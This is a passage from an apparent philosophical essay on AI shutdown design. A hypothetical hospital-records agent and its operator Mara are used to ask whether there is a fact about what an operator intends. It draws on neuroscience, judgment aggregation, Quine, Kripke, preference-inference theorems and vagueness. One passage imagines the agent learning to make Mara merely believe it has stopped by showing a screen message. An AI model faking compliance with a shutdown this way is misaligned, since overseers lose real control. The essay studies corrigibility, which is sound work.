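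A shutdown trigger could, in principle, use the same technique and stop the agent before Mara touched the button. But according to the review, the point of no return varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed. The review therefore advises, with good reason, against triggering any critical action this way. A person would gain a little speed but lose the chance to reconsider, which Mara used at 14:10.

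Recent experiments interrupt people before they act instead of asking them afterwards. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) had 51 people type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. At random moments a tone interrupted them, and they were asked on screen whether they had been about to type their next word, and if so which. The results suggest that people become aware of an intention more than a second before acting, much earlier than Libet's students reported. The researchers use a model with two thresholds, in which people will acknowledge an intention if asked once it passes the lower threshold, but notice it unprompted only once it passes the higher one. Between the two, Mara might truthfully say "yes, I was about to stop it" although she had not yet noticed the intention herself. Asking her would then be a better test than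 waiting for her to announce a decision, unless the question helped her make one.

Researchers still disagree about whether the early part of the readiness potential accompanies a felt intention. Huang and colleagues found that a similar signal was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) did not find this in *Probing for intentions*. They told 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone and then report whether they had been preparing to move. When the researchers excluded trials in which the tone came too late for people to stop themselves, the build-up before the tone was unrelated to what people reported. When they included those trials, a link seemed to appear, which may explain why some earlier studies had found one.

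All these experiments concern small movements within a second or two, and most of the movements had no purpose beyond the task. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move, since they had agreed to take part. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Deciding to stop a hospital's transfer is more like agreeing to take part than like choosing when to flex a finger. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) also cites experiments in which the readiness potential that comes before arbitrary choices seemed to be missing before more deliberate ones. The experiments therefore help to explain how Mara's hand could move and stop within a second at 14:10. But a trigger based on intention should respond to whether she had settled, over the previous ten minutes, that the agent should stop, and the experiments provide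 little evidence about that.

### Three operators and two premises

The operator may also be a team. Suppose Mara shares responsibility for the agent with Daniel, who runs the databases, and Priya, who represents the wards. They agree that they should stop the agent if and only if its errors could harm patients and the old database can take over immediately. Each of them reasons correctly from their own view of these two premises.

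| | Could the errors harm patients? | Can the old database take over? | Stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, and everyone accepts that the two premises together require a stop, but a majority rejects stopping. The majority verdicts are therefore inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. If each of the three members were equally likely to answer yes or no to each premise, and all the answers were independent, the pattern would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent of the time.

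The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives all members equal weight, and settles every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. A team can avoid the conflict by giving up the last requirement. If it votes only on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it stops the agent. If it votes only on the conclusion, the agent carries on and the team has no official view about the premises.

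List and Pettit conclude that some groups have attitudes of their own. A group that tries to be consistent will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject, so its view can't be just a summary of theirs. If it also sticks to its views over time and acts on them, they see no reason to deny that it has beliefs and intentions. On this view, a team that has adopted the rule of voting on premises intends to stop the agent, even though two of its three members think the team shouldn't.

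Other philosophers hold that only the members intend anything. Bratman explains a shared intention as a pattern of individual ones, in which each person intends that they do the thing together, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Only Mara intends that the team stop the agent, so on his account the team has no shared intention to stop it. Margaret Gilbert takes a position between the two, holding that people who jointly commit themselves to doing something intend it as a body, and that none of them can cancel the commitment alone. On her view, if the team had agreed at 14:00 to stop the agent at 14:15, it would still intend to at 14:10, even if each member had privately changed their mind by then.

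The disagreement matters less once the team has voted under an agreed rule. Someone who thinks only members have intentions can say that Daniel and Priya intend to abide by the result, and so to go along with a stop they argued against. Everybody can then agree on what the agent should do. There may even be a clearer fact about a team that has voted than about one person making up her mind, because somebody can count the votes and record the time. However, the votes may not match what people believe. If the team votes on the premises, Daniel can prevent the stop by denying that the errors could harm patients, although he thinks they could.

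Before a vote, or without an agreed rule, the team's intention can be indeterminate even if every member's view is definite. An agent can't always settle it by working out how the team would vote if somebody called a vote now, because the result depends on whether they would vote on the premises or on the conclusion. If they have never discussed this, no fact about them settles it. More information about Mara, Daniel and Priya wouldn't help, because the table already contains everything relevant. This is a stronger case of indeterminacy than Mara's hand at 14:10, where a hidden fact about her might still provide the answer.

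A team that votes at different times can also contradict itself. Suppose it accepts the first premise at 14:00 and the second at 14:05, and at 14:10 a majority votes against stopping. The team must then reverse either its latest vote or an earlier one. One person in this position would reconsider whichever premise seemed weaker. The team has no shared view of which premise is weaker unless its members vote on that too, because Daniel and Priya doubt different premises.

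A simpler rule would turn on the trigger as soon as any one member intends to stop the agent, or only when all of them do. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses groups in which any one member can launch something, and others in which any one can spoil it. Suppose the agent is working well, and each of the three has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to stop it. If one is enough, the chance of a needless stop is

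1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or about 27 per cent. If a majority has to agree, it is about 3 per cent. Requiring all three to agree makes a needless stop very unlikely, but it creates the opposite risk. When the agent really should stop, and each member has a 10 per cent chance of failing to see this, there is a 27 per cent chance that somebody blocks the stop. Real colleagues share information and influence each other, so their errors wouldn't be independent, but the direction of the effect is the same.

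If any one member can stop the agent, it does not have to work out what the team as a whole intends, but it would still have to judge whether that member had decided. The same article warns that people who can undo each other's actions may end up in a harmful tug-of-war. If Mara can stop the agent on her own and Daniel can restart it on his own, they could leave the records split between two databases several times in one afternoon, so the team would also need a rule about who may restart it.

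## Is there a fact about what exactly the operator intends?

At 14:15 Mara presses the button and tells a colleague, "I'm stopping it." She is the only operator this time and has made up her mind, so she clearly intends to stop the agent. But "stop it" could describe several quite different outcomes, and she may not have chosen between them.

### What "stop it" covers

Suppose the agent has started a second program that checks the copied records against the originals and corrects any errors in the copies. The agent has also scheduled a task to restart the transfer at midnight if it is incomplete. Mara's words leave at least four points open.

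| Open point | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| For how long? | Pause until Mara says otherwise | End the job and delete the agent |
| Which programs? | Only the one copying records | Also the checking program and the midnight restart |
| When? | At once, even in the middle of a record | After finishing the current patient's file |
| What about the work already done? | Leave the copied records where they are | Move them back to the old database |

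If each of the four points can go either way independently, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways of doing what she said, and some are much worse than others. Stopping in the middle of a record is fastest, but it could leave a patient in the new database with a blood group but no list of allergies. Moving the records back would be tidier, but the agent would have to keep working for hours after its operator had told it to stop.

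Soares and colleagues use a construction example to raise the same difficulty. An agent that runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world could save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent halfway through a construction project immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started to build, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues also worry that an agent ordered to dispose of dangerous materials before shutting down could follow the wording of the order but defeat its purpose. Similarly, an agent that had to make the hospital's records safe before stopping might keep finding more records to check.

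In all these cases the shutdown trigger is on, and the uncertainty is about what the shutdown goal, U_S, should reward. Soares and colleagues assume for most of their paper that the programmers already have a suitable U_S, though they admit this is unrealistic. If U_S is supposed to reward whatever the operator means by "stop", there has to be a fact about what the operator means.

### Cases the operator has never considered

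A person's intention can rule something out even if they have never thought about it. Mara has never considered whether stopping the agent should include wiping the new database, but she would immediately say no, because she is stopping the agent to protect patients' records.

The legal scholar Ferzan argues that an intention is broader than any one description of it. Someone who intends to kill Sally intends this under everything "Sally" means to them, which is why a court can treat it as an intention to kill a human being. Few people would accept that someone could intend to decapitate a person without intending to kill them. On this view, Mara's intention to stop "it" includes what she knows about "it", for instance that it is changing patients' records. If she knows that the checking program changes them too, her intention plausibly covers both programs.

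The midnight restart is harder, because Mara has never heard of it. Suppose she would say no if a colleague asked, "Do you want it starting up again while you're asleep?", but yes if the colleague asked, "Shall we leave tonight's run in place, while the wards are quiet?" How she would answer each question is a fact about her at 14:15, but in neither case does she seem to be reporting an intention she already had. Someone who knew everything about her brain could predict both answers and still have no reason to treat one of them as what she meant.

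### Arguments that content is never fully fixed

Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that such gaps also occur in ordinary cases. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could do so in a way that fits any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He thought this was also true of people who share a language.

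In the same way, Mara's "it" might refer to the running program, to its attached parts or to its present stage. This hardly matters to the agent, because stopping any one of them stops the others. Rival manuals also have to fit everything Mara is disposed to say, including her two answers about the midnight restart. Her conflicting dispositions cause the difficulty there, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on a single manual. Quine thought that manuals could also disagree about whole sentences, which would be more serious, but he argued for this more from general considerations than from examples.

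Saul Kripke drew a more radical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he considers someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines an odd operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

When this person works out 68 + 57, they answer 125. But everything they have done before fits quus as well as plus. What makes it true that they meant plus all along, and that 5 would be the wrong answer?

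We can invent a similar word for Mara. To "stap" a program is to stop it if it runs on one machine and to slow it down if it runs on several. Mara has only ever stopped programs on one machine, and this agent runs on two, so her past doesn't show that she means "stop" rather than "stap". She may have told herself that stopping means ending every process, but "ending" and "every" raise the same problem. On Kripke's argument, her dispositions can't settle it either. They are finite, they include her mistakes (when tired, she might be disposed to forget the second machine), and they concern what she would do, whereas meaning concerns what she ought to do to be consistent with what she meant. Kripke also rejects an appeal to the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity can help people choose between two claims about a fact but can't establish what the fact would consist in.

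If this argument works, no fact rules out any reading of what Mara intends, even an absurd one. As Kripke interprets him, Wittgenstein answers that other people count someone as meaning plus when their sums agree often enough with everyone else's. Mara's colleagues would all agree with her that an agent that has only slowed down has not stopped, so she counts as meaning "stop". This answer works for ordinary cases but not for the midnight restart, because the staff have no settled practice for her to agree with.

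Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs and meanings together. Suppose Mara says "The agent has stopped" while the checking program is still running. Her belief is false if "the agent" includes the checking program and true if it doesn't. Davidson's rule, the principle of charity, is to interpret people as mostly right and reasonable. More than one interpretation may satisfy this rule, but he compared the difference to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts.

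Daniel Dennett allowed for larger differences. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, by each treating some of the behaviour as noise, and that no deeper fact would show which was right. One interpreter might think Mara wants to end the transfer for good, and dismiss her remark that "we'll pick this up tomorrow" as politeness. Another might think she wants a pause, and dismiss "I'm finished with this thing" as temper. Unlike a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this difference affects what should be done, because it determines whether the agent should delete itself. Dennett didn't think such cases were common. He illustrated them by constructing a small crossword with two complete solutions, and noted that a large one would be hard to make. Similarly, the more Mara says and does,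 the less likely two very different accounts of her are to fit equally well.

### What could fix the content

One reply is that a thought is about whatever causes it in the right way. Kripke himself defended a causal account of how names refer. Mara's thought is about the program on her hospital's servers, not an identical program at another hospital, because she has been reading the entries of the program at her own hospital. However, the causes of her thought also include a log file and a screen. If a clerk's typing error caused her to think that the agent had made a mistake, her thought would not be about the clerk. Ruth Millikan answers that content depends on what a mental state has the function of tracking, given the history of evolution and learning that produced it. This explains how a thought can be mistaken, but a function may be no more specific than the history behind it, and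 nothing in Mara's history concerned midnight restarts.

Functional theories explain a mental state's content by its role in a person's thinking. They fit well with Bratman's plan-based account of intention. If Mara has told the wards to use the old database until tomorrow, a restart at midnight would upset her plans. If she has asked the IT department to keep the agent's settings, she isn't planning to delete it. On this view, her arrangements are evidence of her intention and also partly determine it. They rule out many of the 16 readings and leave open only the points on which she has arranged nothing.

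David Lewis argued that what a person means depends partly on the world outside their head. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he claimed that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that when several properties fit a person's use of words, an interpreter should prefer the more natural ones. Addition is more natural than quus, and stopping is more natural than "stapping", so this rules out absurd readings even for cases Mara has never considered. Sceptics doubt that the world ranks properties by naturalness. Even if it does, pausing and ending a program both seem reasonably natural, as do stopping a program and stopping it together with everything it started, so naturalness may not settle which one Mara means.

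The agent could also ask Mara what she intends. People don't usually learn their own intentions by observing themselves, and others normally accept what they say about them. Crispin Wright has argued that a person's sincere judgement, made in good conditions, partly determines what they intend, so Mara's answer could settle a lot. But if she first hears about the midnight restart at 14:19 and answers at 14:20, she may simply have made a new decision, and it would be odd to say that the agent had violated her intention at 14:15. Kripke's sceptic would also ask what fixes the meaning of her answer.

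These positions differ in how much they leave open. Kripke's argument, without the answer he finds in Wittgenstein, leaves no fact about what anybody means, which is as much a problem for buttons labelled "stop" as for intentions. Dennett's position occasionally leaves large gaps. Quine's point about reference and Davidson's about interpretation leave differences that rarely affect what an agent should do, and the replies from Lewis and from causal and functional theories rule out most absurd readings. A shutdown system has a more serious problem when Mara has no relevant plans and her answer depends on how somebody asks, because none of these replies supplies a fact about what she intends.

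### Telling goals from errors

Computer scientists have met a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. When the agent recorded the wrong blood group at 14:07, Mara was on the phone and didn't press the button. She may want correct blood groups and have missed the error, or she may not care about blood groups, in which case she made no mistake.

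Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They divide a person into a goal, R, which scores actions, and a planner, p, which turns any goal into behaviour and includes all the person's errors and biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, a planner and a goal are compatible with that behaviour when

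p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner makes this equation true. Suppose there are only three situations. Mara stops the agent when a name is wrong, lets it continue when only an accent is missing, and lets it continue when a blood group is wrong and she is on the phone. The following accounts all predict exactly this behaviour.

| What she wants | How her goal scores actions | How she chooses |
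|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | +1 for stopping at a wrong name or blood group, or for ignoring a missing accent; −1 for the opposite | Picks the best action, but overlooks errors while on the phone |
| Nothing | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed habit, whatever her goal is |
| To do exactly what she does | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the highest score |
| To avoid exactly what she does | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the lowest score |
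| Inaccurate records | The first row with plus and minus exchanged | Reverses the scores, then chooses as in the first row |

The last row works because two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that reverses a goal before acting on it, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

These accounts would lead a helpful agent to do very different things. On the first, it should point out the wrong blood group. On the third, it has nothing to improve, since Mara already does everything she wants. On the last, it should help wrong names get past her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an agent does, the evidence allows some goal under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Watching Mara for longer wouldn't help, because their proof already assumes that the agent knows what she would do in every situation.

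Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Any such program is enough to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Adding a few lines to that shortest program produces the second, third or fourth row of the table, so those rows are about as simple as any account can be. The last row differs from the first by only two minus signs. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the correct account was a single symbol.

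They also argue, less conclusively, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe human errors exactly. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of questions can change how someone assesses their own values.

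This part of the argument may prove too much, because similar reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but someone could instead put the entire history of the world into the initial conditions and have no laws. If physicists can still use simplicity to find the right laws, perhaps an agent can also use it to find the right goals. Mara's behaviour presumably results from what she wants and how she thinks, so the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate it. This objection weakens the claim that the sensible account is unusually complex, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account, which is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

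Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an even smaller example. A machine presses one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. The machine may like the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it to do what it wants. Or the switch may change which button it likes. Anyone can read the machine's entire program, but it fits all three descriptions equally well. An agent that could influence Mara would likewise have to decide whether it had changed her mind, overridden her wishes or helped her to act on them.

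Commenters on Armstrong's post thought that a few natural assumptions would rule out the absurd accounts. One had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning when they could have stabbed themselves, which seems enough to reject any goal on which stabbing would have been better. Armstrong replied that excluding particular goals is easy but leaves a vast number of others, and that anyone who supplied enough facts to exclude them all would in effect be writing the right goal by hand. The commenters are probably right about the wildest accounts of Mara, because a designer can safely assume that operators who press a stop button usually want the system to stop. But the designer can't tell from this assumption whether Mara cares about blood groups.

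Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the problem can be solved by adding assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. They infer that people must share many of these, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The theorem therefore shows that Mara's behaviour and a preference for simplicity don't determine her goals, but there may still be a fact about what those goals are. For a philosopher like Dennett, who thinks that nothing deeper than patterns in behaviour makes an interpretation correct, this comes close to real indeterminacy. Someone who thinks that the facts lie in her brain would conclude only that the agent is looking in the wrong place.

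An appendix to the same paper gives an example of what looking inside could reveal. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, in which case her program calls if the cards give her more than a 50 per cent chance of winning. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, in which case her program calls if his behaviour suggests that her chance is below 50 per cent, as his confident play does here. Reading the program would reveal which motive she has, provided the variable named after the cards represents the cards. For a human brain, an investigator would have to establish what each state represents, which requires a theory of content.

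### What later work adds

Researchers have since studied how much an agent can learn once it has some assumptions about how people make decisions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that a person's biases can in principle be estimated, given enough data and an accurate model of the decision process. *More Than Irrational* (2025) tries to infer a user's memory limits and beliefs from behaviour instead of treating the user as irrational. These methods make the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so they don't contradict the theorem.

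But assumptions about how people's preferences produce their behaviour will never be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a complete account of this process would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model makes the inferred goal slightly wrong or very wrong. They cite experiments in which inaccurate models of human choice led to large errors about people's goals and better models reduced those errors. They also note that several goals can produce the same behaviour even in someone who never makes a mistake.

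Experiments on the user can sometimes help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose Mara is choosing between tools for finding bad entries. She recognises a success 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a failure for a success 20 per cent of the time. If a tool really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, she will think it succeeds with probability

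0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62

If the same is true of every tool, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose tools really have the success rates she perceives, no matter how long the observer watches.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, while a user who has this bias and is confident enough in the option will probably keep choosing it. The test can miss a fixed bias like Mara's in the example. If she never mistook a failure for a success, she would see a run of failures just as an unbiased person would. The result also assumes that the observer knows the rule by which users choose, so it distinguishes one kind of error from another within a model that already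 separates goals from errors. A hospital would also be unlikely to want an agent to plant bad entries to study how its operator reacts.

### Finding the intention in the agent's model

Even if there is a fact about what Mara intends, the agent still has to represent it. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is difficult. People mostly care about things they infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. They belong to a person's model of the world, and an AI system may have a different model.

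People also want these things to be true, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth describes an AI system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the system may learn that they prefer killings to go unreported. In the same way, the hospital agent might learn to make Mara believe that it has stopped, which it could do just by putting a message on her screen.

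The agent can't just learn to bring about what the operator cares about, because that thing may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. There are no ghosts for an AI system to help. If the system adopts the person's model of the world, it will make false predictions, but a more accurate model has no variable for what the person cares about.

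Mara's idea of the agent could go wrong in less exotic ways. She thinks of "it" as one program that does the copying. The agent's own model might contain a dozen processes on two servers, a schedule and a set of saved instructions, with nothing labelled "the agent". There are then at least three possibilities:

- One variable matches what she means, but the agent has picked another. In training, for example, operators always stopped it when a warning light was on, and it learned to respond to the light.
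- Several variables match equally well. "The copying processes", "all the processes" and "the whole job, including the restart" fit everything she has said and planned.
- No variable matches. She intends to stop "the main program" and assumes that the helpers will then stop too, but there is no main program, because the processes run as equals.

The problem is a failure to find the right variable only in the first case, where the designer can fix it with more varied training or by inspecting the agent's model. In the other two cases, further searching won't help. Mara could look at how the system works and decide what she wants stopped, but she would then be making her intention more precise, not just reporting it.

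Wentworth himself expects many concepts to match. Even an alien would notice the pattern that people call a tree, because studying one tree helps to predict others. With Lorell, he has worked out when a match is certain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty to Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They consider two agents that agree in their predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the sets by a latent variable. The first agent can be sure that the second agent's variable determines its own, whatever the second agent's model looks like, only if its own variable meets two conditions:

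- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either region reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the exact movements of the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

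Suppose Mara's variable is "the transfer is running", and X₁ and X₂ are the activity on the two servers. If the servers always start and stop together, the activity on either one shows whether the transfer is running. If the details of their activity are otherwise unrelated, both conditions hold, and any model that makes the same predictions and explains the connection must contain the information in her variable. But if one server stops at 14:15 and the other continues until 14:25, the activity on one server is not enough to determine whether the transfer is running, so redundancy fails. The theorem allows for small errors, but these are averaged over all situations, so a variable could match almost perfectly during months of normal work and still fail to match during the ten minutes of a shutdown.

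Where the conditions fail, two models may still share a concept, but nothing guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell note that concepts often do match in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. It is less clear how far the mathematics explains this. In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post, someone studying the theory complains of big gaps in the existing work and vague links between the mathematics and actual kinds of concepts.

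A designer can use such matches to decide when to rely safely on an operator's intention. "Running" and "not running" are probably clear enough to both Mara and the agent when all the processes are active or all have ended. Their concepts are most likely to diverge on partial shutdowns, helpers and scheduled restarts, which are also the cases Mara is least likely to have considered.

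## What should an agent do when no fact settles whether to stop?

At 14:10, Mara's hand is halfway to the button, and nothing about her may settle whether she intends to stop the hospital agent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, Émile Borel wrote in 1907 that the question of whether a word like "heap" applies is "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". People can often decline to answer a badly put question, but the agent still has to do something.

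What the agent should do depends partly on what a borderline case is. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names three of the most popular theories: that there is a hidden fact, that there are many acceptable ways to draw the line, and that truth comes in degrees.

### Three theories of a borderline case

Timothy Williamson holds that a sharp line separates people who intend something from people who don't. On his view, Mara was on one side of that line at 14:10, but nobody can find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that the line's position depends on how a great many speakers use the word "intend", and Williamson thinks it is as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. Slightly different usage would have put the line somewhere else, so anyone who guessed right about a case close to it would only have been lucky.

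If Williamson is right, the agent should treat Mara's intention as an unknown fact, like whether it rained last night, and act on a probability of, say, 60 per cent. But this uncertainty would be strange. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just crossed the exact threshold of old age, and Mara could hardly worry that she began to intend to stop the agent three seconds after 14:10 rather than four. A designer might also wonder why a shutdown should depend on a boundary that would shift if other people used the word "intend" slightly differently.

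Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, truth and logic* (1975), held that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, called a sharpening. One sharpening of "intend" might cover anyone whose hand is moving towards the button for a purpose, while another covers only people who have finished deliberating. Mara intends to stop the agent on the first but not on the second, so "Mara intends to stop me" is neither true nor false. "Mara either intends to stop me or doesn't" is still true, because it holds on every sharpening. Awkwardly, the theory also makes "There was an exact moment when Mara began to intend it" true, since every sharpening picks some moment, even though they don't all pick the same one.

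On the third theory, "Mara intends to stop me" might be true to degree 0.6, where 1 is completely true and 0 completely false. The theory suits a case that seems to lie partway between two others. But it replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences true to degree 0.6 and those slightly truer. In the usual version, joining two claims with "and" produces a claim only as true as the less true of the two. "Mara intends to stop me and she doesn't" would then be true to degree 0.4, although it contradicts itself.

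Accepting one of these theories also commits an agent to an attitude towards indeterminate claims. In *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, Robert Williams (2014) points out that calling a claim indeterminate might require people to disbelieve it, suspend judgement or be half confident in it, and that they can't assess a theory of indeterminacy until they know which. He prefers a variant of Fine's theory, on which exactly one sharpening is correct but it is indeterminate which one.

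| Theory | "Mara intends to stop me" at 14:10 | What the agent should think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | True or false, but nobody can find out | Ordinary uncertainty, such as a probability of 0.6 |
| Sharpenings (Fine) | Neither true nor false | No confidence in it, and none in its denial |
| Sharpenings (Robert Williams) | Indeterminate whether it is true | Torn between full confidence and none |
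| Degrees of truth | True to degree 0.6 | Confidence of 0.6 |

These differences can change what a program does. A designer might write "Stop if it is true that Mara intends to stop you; otherwise carry on" or "Carry on if it is true that Mara does not intend to stop you; otherwise stop". The two instructions are equivalent in ordinary logic. On Fine's theory they conflict at 14:10, because neither condition is met, so the first keeps the agent running and the second stops it.

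Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the general point with a bowerbird, which collects blue things. The bird can peck right to gain one blue object or left to gain two that are borderline blue. If it values an object only when it is true that the object is blue, and borderline cases are neither true nor false, it should peck right. If truth comes in degrees and each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left is worth 1.2, compared with 1 for pecking right, so it should peck left. At degree 0.4, pecking left is worth only 0.8, so it should peck right. So a designer who never thinks about vagueness may still settle what happens in borderline cases by the choice of wording.

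### Alpha and the Cabinet

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) is the fullest treatment of how to act in such cases. Its main example comes from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, which disrupts his body and mind so much that it is indeterminate whether he survives. Someone called Omega walks out. No further investigation would reveal whether Omega is Alpha.

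Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. Before he enters the Cabinet, a broker offers him an investment that costs $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the $100 on a last party. Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100, any further years of life as +100, the investment payout as +100 and the party as +10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
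|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of definitely surviving, he could weight each outcome by its probability. Investing would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and rejecting would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest. With the Cabinet, he knows all the relevant facts, but they include no probabilities he could use to weight the outcomes.

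Williams asks what Alpha would do if he faced the offer repeatedly, with his memory wiped each time and sometimes with a different prize. Alpha's choices could follow four main patterns, each with a counterpart for an agent that can't settle whether its operator intends to stop it.

| Pattern | Alpha | The hospital agent in borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Invests whatever the prize | Always stops |
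| Always reject | Never invests | Never stops |
| Threshold | Invests only if the prize is big enough | Stops past some cut-off |
| Inconstant | Sometimes invests and sometimes doesn't, even for the same prize | Stops sometimes |

Williams sketches an argument for the inconstant pattern by ruling out the others. If Alpha always accepts, he treats Omega's interests as his own, as he would if he were definitely Omega. If he always rejects, he treats Omega as a stranger. A threshold would make sense if there were a hidden fact about whether he is Omega, or if identity came in degrees. People who reject both of those theories are left with only the inconstant pattern.

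The argument is weaker for shutdown. Alpha is purely selfish, so his choices should depend only on whether he is Omega. But a designer also cares about patients' safety and about being able to predict what the agent will do. An agent can always stop in borderline cases as a precaution, without regarding them as clear cases of intention.

### Choosing without averaging

Williams supports the inconstant pattern with two rules. The first, Caprice (a name he takes from Brian Weatherson), permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject. But Caprice would also permit him to invest every time, so Williams adds a second, Randomize. Under this rule, if an act is best on a proportion k of the sharpenings, Alpha should choose it with probability k.

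Suppose Mara's reach counts as an intention to stop the agent on six out of ten sharpenings, and the agent loses 10 points for either kind of mistake. The agent could also pause and ask her, which loses it 2 points whatever she intends.

| | Mara intends to stop it | Mara doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −10 |
| Carry on | −10 | 0 |
| Pause and ask | −2 | −2 |

Under Randomize, the agent stops with a chance of 0.6 and otherwise carries on. That chance stays the same if the penalty for carrying on against Mara's intention rises from 10 points to 1,000, because the best act under each sharpening doesn't change. An agent that ignored a hundredfold increase in possible harm would be hard to defend in a hospital.

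The rules also forbid the pause, because it isn't best in either column. If the agent were 60 per cent sure that Mara intended to stop it, it would lose 4 points on average by stopping, 6 by carrying on and 2 by pausing, so pausing would be the obvious choice. Williams accepts this kind of result. He describes a patient on the border between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive and no treatment is best if the patient is dead, so a cheap, mediocre treatment is never best. Doctors who were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive might reasonably choose it as a compromise. If no fact settles whether the patient is alive, then under Williams's model they may not choose it and must pick arbitrarily between the other two.

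A more permissive rule avoids this. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* defends "maximality", the rule that a person should prefer one act to another only if the first does better under every probability assignment they consider reasonable. Applied to sharpenings, maximality rules out an act only if a single alternative beats it on all of them. Stopping beats pausing in the first column but loses to it in the second, and carrying on does the reverse, so maximality permits the pause.

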